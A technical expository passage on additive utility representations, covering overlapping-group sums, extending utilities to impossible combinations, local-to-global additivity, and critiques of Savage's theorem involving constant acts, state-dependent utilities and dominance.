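When utility is not a sum over single components, it may still be a sum over groups of components that can overlap, such as f(x, y) + g(y, z). This property is called generalized additive independence, and Braziunas and Boutilier's car-rental model is an example. Fishburn's condition for it is that the agent must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give each chosen group the same joint probabilities. Matching the probabilities of single components is not enough, because the agent may care which properties occur together within a group.

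For the form f(x, y) + g(y, z), this means an even chance of (x, y, z) or (x′, y, z′) is as good as an even chance of (x, y, z′) or (x′, y, z). In both lotteries, x, x′, z and z′ each occur with y half the time. The agent may care how Monday combines with Tuesday and how Tuesday combines with Wednesday, but with Tuesday fixed it doesn't care how Monday combines with Wednesday.

Fishburn also gives a formula for the value of any outcome. One adds the values of outcomes that depart from a reference in only one group, then corrects for the overlaps. Suppose that over four days of staying in (A) or walking (B), the utility is a sum over neighbouring pairs. With AAAA as the reference,

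U(BBBB) = U(BBAA) + U(ABBA) + U(AABB) − U(ABAA) − U(AABA).

The first three terms count Tuesday's and Wednesday's walks twice, so the subtracted terms remove the extra count. For n days with two options each, a chain like this needs 2n numbers. Ten days need 20, compared with 11 for a pure sum.

With the chain, we can calculate the value of any sequence of days from the scores of its neighbouring pairs, even if nobody has lived through the whole sequence, but we can't calculate the score of a new pair. Suppose that, over three days, we know the value of every outcome except the two with walks on both Tuesday and Wednesday, ABB and BBB. We can't work out either value from the others, but by the three-day rule given earlier, U(BBB) − U(ABB) = U(BBA) − U(ABA). So we know how much a walk on Monday would add if walks followed on Tuesday and Wednesday, even though we don't know the value of either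 outcome.

### Sums that hold with one component fixed

Bergstrom's commuter can illustrate a sum that holds only with a third component fixed. Suppose that with gasoline she drives to work and cycles at weekends, and without gasoline she cycles everywhere. With invented numbers, her utilities might be:

| | Neither | Bicycle | Car | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| No gasoline | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

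In each row, the totals are sums of a score for the car and a score for the bicycle, but these scores differ between the rows. Her utility is f(x, z) + g(y, z), the same form as in the three-day case, with gasoline (z) in Tuesday's place. Within either row, three totals determine the fourth. But we can't work out what a car is worth without gasoline from its value of 5 with gasoline.

Qin and Rommeswinkel (2017), in *Conditionally Additive Utility Representations*, identify the rankings that such a function can represent, also called quasi-separable preferences. They keep Debreu's topological conditions but require x and y to be separable from each other only when z is fixed. Both must also matter at every value of z.

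The remaining condition makes utilities comparable between values of z. It concerns two rectangles of four outcomes, each made from two options for x and two for y, with the rectangles at different values of z. If three corners of one rectangle tie with the matching corners of the other, the fourth corners must tie too. The ranking then determines the utility function except for its unit and zero.

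The ranking by (x + y)^z, with positive x and y and with z between 1 and 2, violates this condition, even though the order at each value of z depends only on the sum x + y. At z = 1, the outcomes (2,2), (7,2), (2,7) and (7,7) have the values 4, 9, 9 and 14. At z = 2, the outcomes (1,1), (2,1), (1,2) and (2,2) have the values 4, 9, 9 and 16. The first three values are the same in both cases, but the fourth differs. Calculating the fourth value at z = 2 by addition from the other three would give 9 + 9 − 4 = 14 instead of 16.

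Qin and Rommeswinkel give (f(x) + g(y))h(z) as an example of a utility function that their condition excludes. This seems to be a mistake, because it expands to f(x)h(z) + g(y)h(z), which has the form they allow.

With more than three components, the form can extend in two ways. In a chain, each day's term also depends on the day before, as it might for someone with a habit. Alternatively, every term can depend on the same reference point, such as what a person's neighbours own. As long as the neighbours' possessions stay fixed, the value of any bundle is the sum of the scores for the person's own goods, even for bundles the person could never afford. But if the neighbours buy a new car, every score may change, and the new scores can't be worked out from the old ones.

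## When only some combinations can occur

Many combinations of local properties are impossible for ordinary reasons. In *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, Mongin and Pivato (2015) point out that what someone can get from a durable good next year depends on how much they use it now, and that a harvest depends on the weather. They distinguish limits on what a person can obtain from limits on what can exist. A shopper can sensibly rank baskets of goods they can't afford, but Mongin and Pivato think it makes no sense to compare impossible objects, so they define preferences only over feasible alternatives.

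Suppose we start with values for the accessible outcomes alone. There may be no additive extension, meaning a sum over local properties that keeps these values and also gives values to the inaccessible outcomes. If there is one, there may be others that give the inaccessible outcomes different values.

### Drawing two components as a graph

Suppose that on Monday someone can stay at home (a), clean the house (b) or travel to the coast (c), and that on Tuesday they can work (p), read (q) or swim in the sea (r). After a day at home or a day of cleaning, the sea is too far away. After travelling to the coast, there is nothing to do but swim. The five accessible outcomes have these values:

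| | p (work) | q (read) | r (swim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (stay at home) | 5 | 7 | – |
| b (clean) | 2 | 4 | – |
| c (travel) | – | – | 6 |

We can draw this as a graph with a point for each of the six options. Each accessible outcome is a line that joins its Monday option to its Tuesday option and is labeled with the outcome's value. An additive extension exists if we can give every point a score so that the scores at the two ends of each line add up to that line's value.

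Four of the lines form a cycle, from a to p to b to q and back to a. Adding and subtracting their values in turn gives

U(a,p) − U(b,p) + U(b,q) − U(a,q) = 5 − 2 + 4 − 7 = 0.

If the utility function is a sum, the result must be zero. Each point on the cycle joins two lines, and we add one line's value and subtract the other's, so the point's score cancels. This works for cycles of any length because every line connects a Monday option to a Tuesday option, so every cycle has an even number of lines.

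Conversely, if the alternating sum is zero around every cycle, an extension exists, and we can build it by following the lines. If we give a the score 0, then p must score 5, q must score 7, and b must score 4 − 7 = −3. The cycle condition guarantees that every route to a point gives it the same score. Here, the route to b through p also gives 2 − 5 = −3. Once we have scored every point we can reach from a, we pick a point in another part of the graph, give it any score, and repeat the process.

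We can check all the cycles at once by calculating the scores from as few lines as possible and then checking the remaining lines against those scores. The example has six points in two connected groups, so four lines are enough to calculate the scores, and the fifth is left to check.

If cleaning on Monday and working on Tuesday were worth 3 instead of 2, the alternating sum would be −1 and no daily scores would fit. Changing any one of the four values by 1 in the right direction would bring the sum back to 0, so the cycle can't be used to tell which value is responsible.

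Checking the interaction for each two-by-two rectangle is enough when every combination can occur, but longer cycles also matter when the table has gaps. Suppose a is possible only with p or q, b only with q or r, and c only with r or p. No rectangle is complete, so there is no interaction to calculate. The six possible outcomes still form a cycle with six lines, and most sets of six values fail the test for that cycle. The Thomsen condition also concerns a cycle with six lines. Its two ties cancel four of the values, so the remaining two must be equal.

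### Forced values and free values

A missing outcome corresponds to a line we haven't drawn. If a path already connects its two options, drawing the line would close a cycle, so the outcome has only one possible value. For example, if we didn't know U(b,p), we could follow the path from b through q and a to p and get 4 − 7 + 5 = 2.

The coast options c and r form a group of their own, with no path to the other four. We can therefore give c any score t, as long as r scores 6 − t:

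| | p (work) | q (read) | r (swim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (stay at home) | 5 | 7 | 6 − t |
| b (clean) | 2 | 4 | 3 − t |
| c (travel) | 5 + t | 7 + t | 6 |

Every choice of t gives an additive extension, so any one of the four missing outcomes can take any value, but choosing that value fixes t and therefore the other three values. Suppose the traveller can also read at the coast, and that this outcome, (c,q), has utility 9. Then t = 2, so U(c,p) = 7, U(a,r) = 4 and U(b,r) = 1.

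With m connected groups, the accessible values leave m − 1 numbers undetermined. In each group, we can raise all the Monday scores by some amount and lower all the Tuesday scores by the same amount without changing any accessible value. This allows m shifts, one per group, but shifting every group by the same amount changes no total, so only m − 1 matter. An option that appears in no accessible outcome counts as its own group.

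The forgetful agent has two groups, one containing A on both days and the other B on both days, so one number is free. The same is true of two identical copies that must choose alike.

The value of 9 for reading at the coast joined the two groups without closing a cycle, so it could not be checked against the other values. A value of 20 would have fitted just as well and would have made U(c,p) 18 instead of 7. If reading is especially pleasant at the coast, the 9 already includes an interaction. The calculation then carries that interaction into U(c,p), and no accessible outcome would reveal the mistake.

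If the utilities around the original cycle don't fit a sum, the value calculated for a missing combination depends on the route. Suppose U(b,p) = 3 and U(c,q) = 9. Calculating U(c,p) through q and a gives U(c,q) − U(a,q) + U(a,p) = 9 − 7 + 5 = 7, while calculating it through q and b gives U(c,q) − U(b,q) + U(b,p) = 9 − 4 + 3 = 8.

Some lotteries have a definite expected utility even though their outcomes don't have definite values. In the original example, U(a,r) + U(c,p) is (6 − t) + (5 + t) = 11 for every t, so a fair coin toss between these two outcomes is worth 5.5 whichever extension we choose. In general, the choice of extension doesn't affect a lottery's expected utility if, for each group, Monday's option and Tuesday's option are equally likely to belong to it.

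### Three or more components

With more than two components, a line in a graph can no longer represent an outcome, because each outcome joins three or more options. Kłopotowski, Nadkarni and Bhaskara Rao, in a paper on when a function of several variables is a sum of functions of one variable each, prove a condition that works for any number of components. It concerns ways of giving finitely many accessible outcomes positive or negative whole-number weights so that, for every option at every component, the weights of the outcomes containing that option add up to zero. An additive extension exists exactly when, for every such choice of weights, the outcomes' values multiplied by their weights also add up to zero.

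A sum has to meet the condition because each local utility ends up multiplied by zero. For two components, the cycle test is the special case in which every weight is 1 or −1.

Three components can require larger weights. Take three days of staying in (A) or walking (B), and suppose we know the values of AAA, BAA, ABA, AAB and BBB. The local utilities cancel in

2U(AAA) − U(BAA) − U(ABA) − U(AAB) + U(BBB),

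so this has to be zero. If the first four values are 1, 3, 4 and 6, BBB must be worth 3 + 4 + 6 − 2 = 11. No choice of weights limited to 1 and −1 makes these five outcomes cancel. Kłopotowski and colleagues also construct a set of 26 outcomes with three components that needs a weight of at least 5, and they note that similar sets can require weights as large as we like.

Being connected is also no longer enough to determine a missing value. Suppose only AAA and BBA can occur, because Monday and Tuesday always match and Wednesday is always spent indoors. The two outcomes share Wednesday's A, so all five options that occur are connected. But their values determine only the total that the walks on Monday and Tuesday add, not how much each walk adds, so ABA can have any value.

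Nor does it help to link only those outcomes that differ at a single component. Kłopotowski and colleagues give an example equivalent to AAA, AAB, BBA and BBB. The first two outcomes are linked, as are the last two, and neither pair contains a cycle. The four values still have to pass a test, because walking on Wednesday must add the same amount in both pairs:

U(AAB) − U(AAA) = U(BBB) − U(BBA).

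We can represent all these cases with a matrix that has a row for each accessible outcome and a column for each option, with a 1 wherever the outcome contains the option and a 0 elsewhere. The local utilities solve a system of linear equations, one per row. These equations determine the value of a missing outcome if and only if the row it would have is a weighted sum of the accessible rows. Its value is then the same weighted sum of the accessible values.

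The number of free values is the rank of the matrix for all combinations minus the rank of the matrix for accessible outcomes. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others. If the components have m_1, ..., m_n options, the matrix for all combinations has rank m_1 + ... + m_n − (n − 1). In the example with matching Mondays and Tuesdays, the full matrix has rank 6 − 2 = 4 and the four accessible rows have rank 3, so one value is free. With two components and m connected groups, m − 1 values are free.

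### When we know only a ranking

The condition on weights resembles the test for finite rankings in the previous section. If we repeat each outcome as many times as the size of its weight, with positive weights in one list and negative weights in another, we get the balanced lists used there. When the utilities are given, they must have the same total in both lists, while a ranking only has to avoid making one list better than the other when their outcomes are compared in pairs.

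This test for rankings also works when only some combinations can occur. Fishburn's *Additive utilities with finite sets* (1967) develops the theory for any subset of the combinations of finitely many options. His *Additive representations of real-valued functions on subsets of product sets* addresses the corresponding problem when the utilities are given as numbers instead of a ranking.

Simpler tests can miss violations when combinations are missing. Wakker (1991), in *Additive Representations on Rank-Ordered Sets. I. The Algebraic Approach*, gives an example with four components and only four outcomes, which the agent ranks as follows, from best to worst:

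(1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, −1, 1), (0, 0, −1, 1), (0, 0, 0, 0).

We might test this ranking by taking two outcomes that share an option, replacing that option in both, and checking that the preference stays the same. The ranking passes automatically because no two of the four outcomes differ at just one component, so there is nothing to compare. But no sum can represent the ranking, because the agent prefers (0, 0) to (−1, 1) at the last two components when the first two are (1, 1), and has the opposite preference when they are (0, 0). If every combination could occur, replacing one shared option at a time would have revealed the reversal, but here the intermediate outcomes can't occur.

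With infinite sets, a ranking can pass the test even though no finite local utilities represent it. Suppose each of two components can be any fraction from 0 to 1, and the agent considers the second only to break ties in the first. No pair of finite lists violates the test. But every increase in the first component, however small, has to add more utility than raising the second from 0 to 1. Infinitely many such increases fit between 0 and 1, so the local utilities could not all be finite.

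In 1974, Jean-Yves Jaffray found necessary and sufficient conditions for rankings of any countable set of combinations, first for two components and then for any finite number. A set is countable if we can list its members one after another, as we can with the fractions. Wakker describes these general conditions as very complicated. Fishburn's *A general axiomatization of additive measurement with applications* (1992) gave necessary and sufficient conditions that assume very little about the structure of the set.

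Kłopotowski and colleagues' condition is simpler and covers infinite sets of any size, because it starts from numerical values. Numbers can represent any ranking of a countable set, including that of the agent who uses the second component only to break ties. But no sum represents this agent's ranking, so any values that do represent it fail the condition on weights.

### Sums that fit every small region

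For continuous quantities, one might check whether utility is a sum in a small region around each outcome, then combine these local sums into a single sum for all outcomes. Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993), in *From local to global additive representation*, report that this works when every combination is available, as in Debreu's theorem. It can fail when some combinations are missing.

Wakker (1993), in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets II. The topological approach*, showed where the following argument breaks down, having found it, or small variations on it, in several published papers. The argument starts with a small box of outcomes and a sum that represents the agent's ranking there. We then take an overlapping box with its own sum. Additive representations on a box are unique apart from their unit and constants, so we can rescale the new sum to agree with the old one where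 the boxes overlap. The argument repeats this step until the boxes cover every outcome.

One of his examples has a U-shaped domain made from three overlapping rectangles:

- On the left, x runs from 0 to 3 and y from −1 to 2.
- At the bottom, x runs from 2 to 5 and y from −3 to 0.
- On the right, x runs from 4 to 7 and y from −1 to 2.

The agent ranks outcomes by x + y, except that it uses x + 2y in the right-hand rectangle when y is positive. One sum represents this ranking on the left and bottom rectangles together, and another represents it on the bottom and right rectangles together. Four comparisons show that no sum represents it on all three rectangles together.

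On the left, (1,−1) is exactly as good as (0,0), and (1,0) is exactly as good as (0,1). In a sum, raising y from −1 to 0 must then add as much as raising x from 0 to 1, and so must raising y from 0 to 1, so the two increases in y add the same amount. On the right, (6,−1) is exactly as good as (5,0), but (5,1) is better than (6,0). There, raising y from 0 to 1 must add more than raising it from −1 to 0, which contradicts the result on the left.

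The problem arises because the gap in the U splits the outcomes with y = 1 into two separate pieces, one on each side. Joining sums together around the bottom of the U never compares these pieces directly, so y = 1 can get a different score in each.

Chateauneuf and Wakker prove that no such conflict arises if three sets are connected:

- **The domain.** Its interior must be in one piece, so that a chain of overlapping boxes can reach every outcome.
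- **Each slice.** If we fix one component at any value, the outcomes in the interior with that value must be in one piece. Two distant boxes then can't give the same option conflicting scores, because a chain of overlapping boxes connects them without changing the option.
- **Each indifference class.** All interior outcomes that are exactly as good as a given one must be in one piece. This ensures that the finished sum gives them all the same value.

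The theorem applies to open domains, which contain none of their boundary points, and assumes that the ranking is continuous and that more is better for each component. Under these conditions, if a sum represents the ranking near each outcome, then a single sum represents it over the whole domain. That sum is unique apart from its unit and constants.

Chateauneuf and Wakker also show that neither the slice condition nor the indifference condition can be dropped. An example with three components in Wakker's paper shows what happens when only indifference classes are split. The domain consists of three adjoining boxes:

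| | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First box | −18 to 0 | −18 to 9 | −18 to 0 |
| Second box | −18 to 0 | −18 to 9 | 0 to 9 |
| Third box | 0 to 18 | −18 to 0 | −18 to 0 |

Let s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3. The agent ranks outcomes by s − 9, but halves this number for outcomes in the second box with s > 9. Outcomes with s > 9 occur only in two separate regions, one in the second box and one in the third. Within each region, a larger s is better, so a sum represents the ranking near every outcome.

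But the agent is indifferent between (−1, 8, 8), where s is 15, and (16, −2, −2), where s is 12. The first box adjoins both of the others, and the agent's comparisons on either side of it require any sum to score each component by its own amount, apart from the choice of unit and constants. Every such sum ranks the first outcome above the second, so no sum can represent all of the agent's preferences, even though its preferences within each region are additive.

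A convex domain, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, meets the conditions on the domain and its slices. Its indifference classes may still be split, so convexity alone doesn't guarantee a sum. Full sets of combinations meet all three conditions. So do sets of lists ordered from best to worst, such as the incomes in a society from highest to lowest. These lists matter in theories where the weight of a result depends on its rank.

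Uzi Segal had used the same connectedness conditions in *Additively separable representations on non-convex sets* (1992), for open sets of numerical outcomes with at least three components. He also gave some results for closed sets, which contain all their boundary points. Chateauneuf and Wakker generalized his results for domains with boundary points and extended the theory to two components and to options that are not numbers.

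A boundary outcome can be ranked and still have no finite utility. Suppose x and y can be any positive amounts, (0,0) is also possible, and the agent ranks outcomes by xy. For positive amounts, log x + log y represents this ranking, and any other sum that does so differs only in its unit and added constants. These sums fall without limit as x and y approach zero. Since (0,0) is worse than every other outcome, its utility would have to be lower than every real number. Chateauneuf and Wakker describe such utilities as "driven to infinity".

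Mongin and Pivato apply the connectedness conditions to plans for consuming several goods over several periods. They assume that preferences about the goods in any one period don't depend on the other periods, and that preferences about any one good over time don't depend on the other goods. If preferences are also continuous and more of each good is always better, then for each feasible plan, a sum with one term for each good in each period represents preferences among the plans close to it. If the set of feasible plans meets the three connectedness conditions, a single sum of this kind represents preferences among all feasible plans.

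In that case, the ranking of feasible plans also determines a number for every infeasible combination of the same amounts, apart from the choice of unit and constants, even though Mongin and Pivato never ask anyone to rank an infeasible plan. They are wary of the assumptions behind the sum, because habits can make today's consumption affect how much a person enjoys the same good tomorrow.

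## Savage's theorem and consequences in states where they cannot occur

Mongin and Pivato leave impossible combinations out of an agent's preferences, whereas Savage requires the agent to rank them all. The components in his theory are states, such as an egg being good or rotten, and the local properties are the consequences the agent would face in each state.

### States, consequences and acts

*Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) retells Savage's example of John, who has to finish an omelet that his wife began. She has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth is still unbroken. John doesn't know whether it is good. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away.

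| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

Each row is an act. An act has one entry per component, like an outcome with two components, but only one of its entries ever comes true. If the egg is good, everything in the right-hand column is counterfactual whatever John does.

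Savage imposes seven postulates on preferences between acts. If an agent's preferences satisfy them, there is exactly one assignment of probabilities to events (sets of states), together with a utility function for consequences, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The utility function is unique apart from its unit and zero. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) notes that it is also bounded, so consequences can't get better without limit. The first six postulates cover acts with finitely many possible consequences, and the seventh extends the result to all other acts.

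John's ranking of the three acts he can perform contains far too little information to determine probabilities and utilities, so Savage counts every function from states to consequences as an act. The omelet table has two states and six different consequences, which makes 6² = 36 acts.

### The sure-thing principle

Savage's second postulate, the sure-thing principle, is separability with states as the components. If two acts have the same consequences in some set of states, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared consequences are. Suppose one ticket pays £10 if a team wins, another pays £10 if it draws, and neither pays anything if it loses. An agent who prefers the first ticket must still prefer it if both tickets also pay £50 for a loss.

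*Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) describes the principle as a cancellation property, and expected utility shows why. With finitely many states, the expected utility of an act f is

U(f) = p(s_1)·u(f(s_1)) + ... + p(s_n)·u(f(s_n)),

which is a sum with one term per state. The local utility of consequence x in state s is p(s)·u(x). In the example, the term for a loss is the same for both tickets, so it cancels. In the other direction, the sure-thing principle covers every group of states, so if at least three states matter and Debreu's other conditions hold, some sum of local utilities represents the agent's preferences. The principle does rule out caring about how a consequence compares with what one would have received in another state.

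Using the principle requires acts that combine parts of other acts, such as one that matches f if the egg is good and g if it is rotten. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, call this operation "cut-and-paste" and point out that Savage takes it for granted. Cutting and pasting John's three rows gives 3 × 3 = 9 acts. One of them produces a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, and no washing-up in either case. Someone who already knew the state of the egg could do this, but John can't see through the shell.

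In all nine acts, every consequence stays in its original column, so the sure-thing principle doesn't by itself require anyone to think about consequences in states where they can't occur.

### What constant acts are for

Preferences among the nine acts still don't determine how likely John thinks it is that the egg is good. Suppose he ranks them by adding one score from each column:

| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
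|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 5 | 0 |
| Break into saucer | 4 | 3 |
| Throw away | 2 | 4 |

Using the saucer is best, with a total of 7. If John thinks the two states are equally likely, we can get these scores by giving the six-egg omelet a utility of 5/0.5 = 10 and the five-egg omelet 4/0.5 = 8. If he thinks the egg has an 80 per cent chance of being good, we can get the same scores from utilities of 5/0.8 = 6.25 and 4/0.2 = 20. If we adjust the other utilities in the same way, each of the nine acts has the same expected utility under the second set of probabilities and utilities as under the first.

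The accounts differ on whether John prefers a six-egg omelet or a five-egg one. None of the nine acts can test this, because the six-egg omelet occurs only with a good egg, and the five-egg omelet with nothing wasted occurs only with a rotten one.

Savage ranks consequences by preferences between constant acts, which are acts that have the same consequence in every state. For example, a six-egg omelet is better than a five-egg one if John prefers an act that gives him a six-egg omelet whatever the state of the egg to one that always gives him a five-egg omelet.

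Savage also needs constant acts to define probability, but two are enough. Suppose one act gives the better of two consequences if event E occurs and the worse one otherwise, and a second act does the same for event F. The agent considers E more probable than F if it prefers the first act. To turn these comparisons into numbers, we can divide the states into n equally likely events, for example by the results of a series of coin tosses. If it takes m of these to cover E, E's probability is about m/n. The postulates require arbitrarily fine divisions and therefore infinitely many states, so John's egg has to be one detail of a much larger world.

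*Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) derives probabilities from conditions on two-outcome acts alone, without assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. Savage's derivation of utilities also requires a constant act for every consequence, because it compares getting a consequence for certain with a bet between a better consequence and a worse one. Gaifman and Liu call this the constant-acts assumption. Savage's proof depends on it, though he never states it.

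In the omelet problem, all six constant acts are impossible, because each consequence in the table can occur in only one state of the egg. The constant act that always yields "six-egg omelet" would have to produce a good six-egg omelet even from five good eggs and a rotten one. Of the 36 acts, only the nine made by cutting and pasting the original acts assign every consequence to a state where it can occur. Gaifman and Liu accept that John could imagine the miracle, but they object that he also has to take it seriously enough to rank it alongside ordinary results and give it a utility.

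*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) defends Savage by arguing that we can add hypothetical acts without changing an agent's preferences among the original ones. This is true of John's nine acts, which keep their order whichever omelet he ranks higher. But Savage's theorem uses the added preferences to determine how probable John thinks a good egg is. If his answers about miraculous omelets are arbitrary, that probability is arbitrary too.

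### Describing consequences locally

Some consequences can occur in any state. A person can win £2 whether the egg is good or rotten, so the constant act for "winning £2" is a guaranteed payment. If the states concern the weather, a person can watch a match on television in any of them. These descriptions are local because they don't mention the state. An agent that already has local utilities for money or matches can value the constant act by adding up those utilities, as it would for any other combination of local properties.

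This works only if the consequence is possible in that state. Watching the match is as impossible in the state "the match is cancelled" as the miraculous omelet. Seeing one's team win is also impossible in every state in which it loses.

A consequence can also be possible in every state but vary in value between states. In an example from Savage, Jane (Gaifman and Liu's name for her) is going on a picnic and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet. She doesn't know whether the picnic will be near water or near a tennis court. She could own the suit in either place, but she would rather have the suit near water and the racquet near a tennis court. Savage's theory needs consequences that keep the same ranking in every state, so he describes them more fully, for example as "a refreshing swim with friends" or as sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racquet while one's friends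 swim.

The fuller descriptions keep the same ranking because they include the relevant facts about the state, but this also means the consequences they describe can't occur in states where those facts differ. For example, Jane's constant act for the swim has to give her the enjoyment of swimming even in a state where she is sitting on the beach holding a racquet.

Gaifman and Liu object to replacing each consequence with a sum of money that John considers equally good, even though sums of money can occur in any state. They say it isn't clear what "equally good" means when John's task is to finish an omelet. They also think that the main attraction of Savage's theory is that it can evaluate things other than money, and that converting everything to money first would lose this advantage.

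### Gaifman and Liu's repair

In 1970, Fishburn pointed out that two states may have no possible consequences in common, as in the omelet table, and he knew of no axiomatic theory that allowed for this.

Gaifman and Liu keep Savage's first six postulates and the cut-and-paste operation, but assume only two constant acts, one better than the other. The better consequence has utility 1 and the worse one 0. For John, these could be receiving £10 and receiving nothing, supposing he can give up the omelet and take the money in either state. Bets between these two consequences determine the probabilities, as they do for Savage.

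Suppose John's probability that the egg is good is 0.8. To measure the utility of the six-egg omelet, we take the act that gives him this omelet if the egg is good and nothing if it is rotten, and compare it with bets that pay £10 in only part of the event "the egg is good", such as when the egg is good and a certain series of coin tosses comes up. If John is indifferent when that part has a probability of 0.6, the omelet's utility is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Similarly, if getting a five-egg omelet only when the egg is rotten is as good to him as £10 with probability 0.1, that omelet's utility is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

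We can now compare the two omelets without putting a six-egg omelet in the state where the egg is rotten. The £10 can occur in both states, so it connects the utilities measured in one with those measured in the other. Similar comparisons work for consequences better than £10 or worse than nothing.

This theory is narrower than Savage's. It gives utilities only to consequences that some act produces with positive probability, and it covers only acts with finitely many consequences. Gaifman and Liu consider this enough, because people choose from finitely many options that have finitely many consequences between them. Savage had considered a similar argument, that one could round the length of a human life to the nearest microsecond and treat a life of over a thousand years as practically impossible, which leaves finitely many lengths. He rejected the argument because it would make infinite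 sets irrelevant to all of applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu answer that applied mathematics uses infinite sets for convenience, while Savage's theory has the philosophical purpose of explaining personal probability, and finite acts are enough for that.

Their 2018 paper also removes Savage's assumption that the union of any infinite sequence of events is also an event. With that assumption, Savage needed at least as many events as there are real numbers, but in their version a countable collection of events can be enough.

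In their 2015 paper, Gaifman and Liu allow a consequence's utility to depend on the event in which it occurs. In their 2018 paper, they give each consequence a single utility, which seems to need a further assumption. Suppose a shop sells ice cream on hot and mild days but never on cold ones, so there is no constant act for ice cream. Savage's first six postulates allow ice cream to have a utility of 0.9 on hot days and 0.4 on mild ones, on the scale set by the two constant acts.

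### Splitting a sum into probability and utility

Suppose an agent's preferences between acts fit a sum in which w_s(x) is the local utility of consequence x in state s. To interpret this as expected utility, we need a probability p_s for each state and a single utility function u such that

w_s(x) = p_s·u(x) + b_s,

where the constants b_s make no difference to any choice. This is possible only if the local utilities have the same shape in every state that matters, meaning that each is a stretched or shrunk copy of the same function, apart from an added constant. For example:

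| | Nothing | Biscuit | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Hot day | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The numbers for a cold day are twice those for a hot day, so we can take the probabilities to be 2/3 and 1/3 and the utilities to be 0, 3 and 9. If a cake on a hot day scored 2 instead of 3, no single utility function would fit, because a cake would add three times as much as a biscuit on a cold day but only twice as much on a hot day.

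Even the original table has other interpretations. Perhaps the agent considers cold and hot days equally likely but enjoys food twice as much when it is cold. The utilities are then 0, 4 and 12 on a cold day and 0, 2 and 6 on a hot one. Multiplying them by the probability of each state, 1/2, gives the same table, so both interpretations rank every act the same way. Any positive probabilities can give this table if we adjust the utilities in each state.

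Savage's theorem selects the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 because it assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Without this assumption, the probabilities aren't unique. His postulates rule out local utilities that differ in shape between states, but they don't rule out a difference in size, because a larger local utility could come from a higher probability or from greater enjoyment.

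*State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) illustrates the problem with two currencies. In a simplified version, a dollar will be worth either 200 yen or 100 yen tomorrow. An agent's local utilities are proportional to the money it receives, and it is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if the rate is 200 and one that pays $1 if the rate is 100. If a dollar has the same utility in both states, the agent must consider the two rates equally likely.

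But we can also describe the tickets in yen. One pays 200 yen in the first state and the other pays 100 yen in the second. If a yen has the same utility in both states, then the probability q of the first state satisfies 200q = 100(1 − q), so q = 1/3. The agent's preferences haven't changed, and they are consistent with Savage's postulates whichever currency we use to list the consequences.

Here, all the constant acts are possible. Someone can receive a dollar for certain or 100 yen for certain. These are different acts, because 100 yen will be worth 50 cents at one exchange rate and a dollar at the other. Avoiding impossible acts therefore doesn't settle the probabilities. Gaifman and Liu's repair doesn't settle them either. The first state has a probability of 1/2 if their two constant acts are a dollar and nothing, and 1/3 if they are 100 yen and nothing.

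An agent that only wants to choose between acts can ignore the problem, because the local utilities w_s(x) already determine its choices. They are also enough when it gets new information. If it learns that the rate is 200, it drops the terms for the other state and compares the rest. Splitting w_s(x) into a probability and a utility matters when somebody wants to infer the agent's beliefs from its choices, as Savage did.

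### Ranking every act and failures of dominance

Counting every function from states to consequences as an act causes another problem when there are infinitely many consequences. Under the principle of dominance, an agent should prefer one act to another if it is at least as good in every state and better throughout some event with positive probability. In *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026), a LessWrong post based on proofs with Jingni Yang, Shuo Li argues that Savage's axioms conflict with this principle.

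*Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* (Stinchcombe, 1997) gives a simple example of such a conflict. The states are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, ..., and the agent spreads its probability evenly over them. The even numbers together have probability 1/2, the multiples of seven have 1/7, and any finite set has probability 0. Suppose an act pays £1/n in state n, and the agent's utility equals the payment in pounds. Only the first k states pay £1/k or more, and together they have probability 0, so the act's expected utility is at most 1/k. This holds for every k, so the expected utility is 0. The agent is therefore indifferent between this act and getting nothing, even though the act pays something in every state.

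The example violates countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a sequence of non-overlapping events is the sum of their probabilities. Each state has probability 0, but all of them together have probability 1. Stinchcombe traces the violation to Savage's requirements that the states can be divided into events of arbitrarily small probability and that every set of states has a probability.

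Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, had already shown that such failures are common. Li's result is more general. If there are countably many states and the consequences form a continuous range, every preference that satisfies Savage's axioms violates dominance somewhere. For uncountably many states, the proof also needs the axiom of constructibility, an optional assumption in set theory. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) emphasizes that the result is conditional. It no longer follows if we require countable additivity, add dominance as an axiom, or suitably restrict the acts, consequences or states.

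Stinchcombe thinks his example involves "not very much dominance", because the better act's advantage is almost certain to be smaller than any given positive amount. He proposes adding extra states so that the probabilities can be countably additive. In the enlarged space, the two acts give the same result with probability 1. However, some sets of states no longer have a probability, so the agent can no longer rank every act. Li sees the indifference as a gap in the argument that coherent preferences protect an agent from choosing something worse, but acknowledges that it doesn't by itself create a money pump, a series of trades that is sure to leave the agent worse off.

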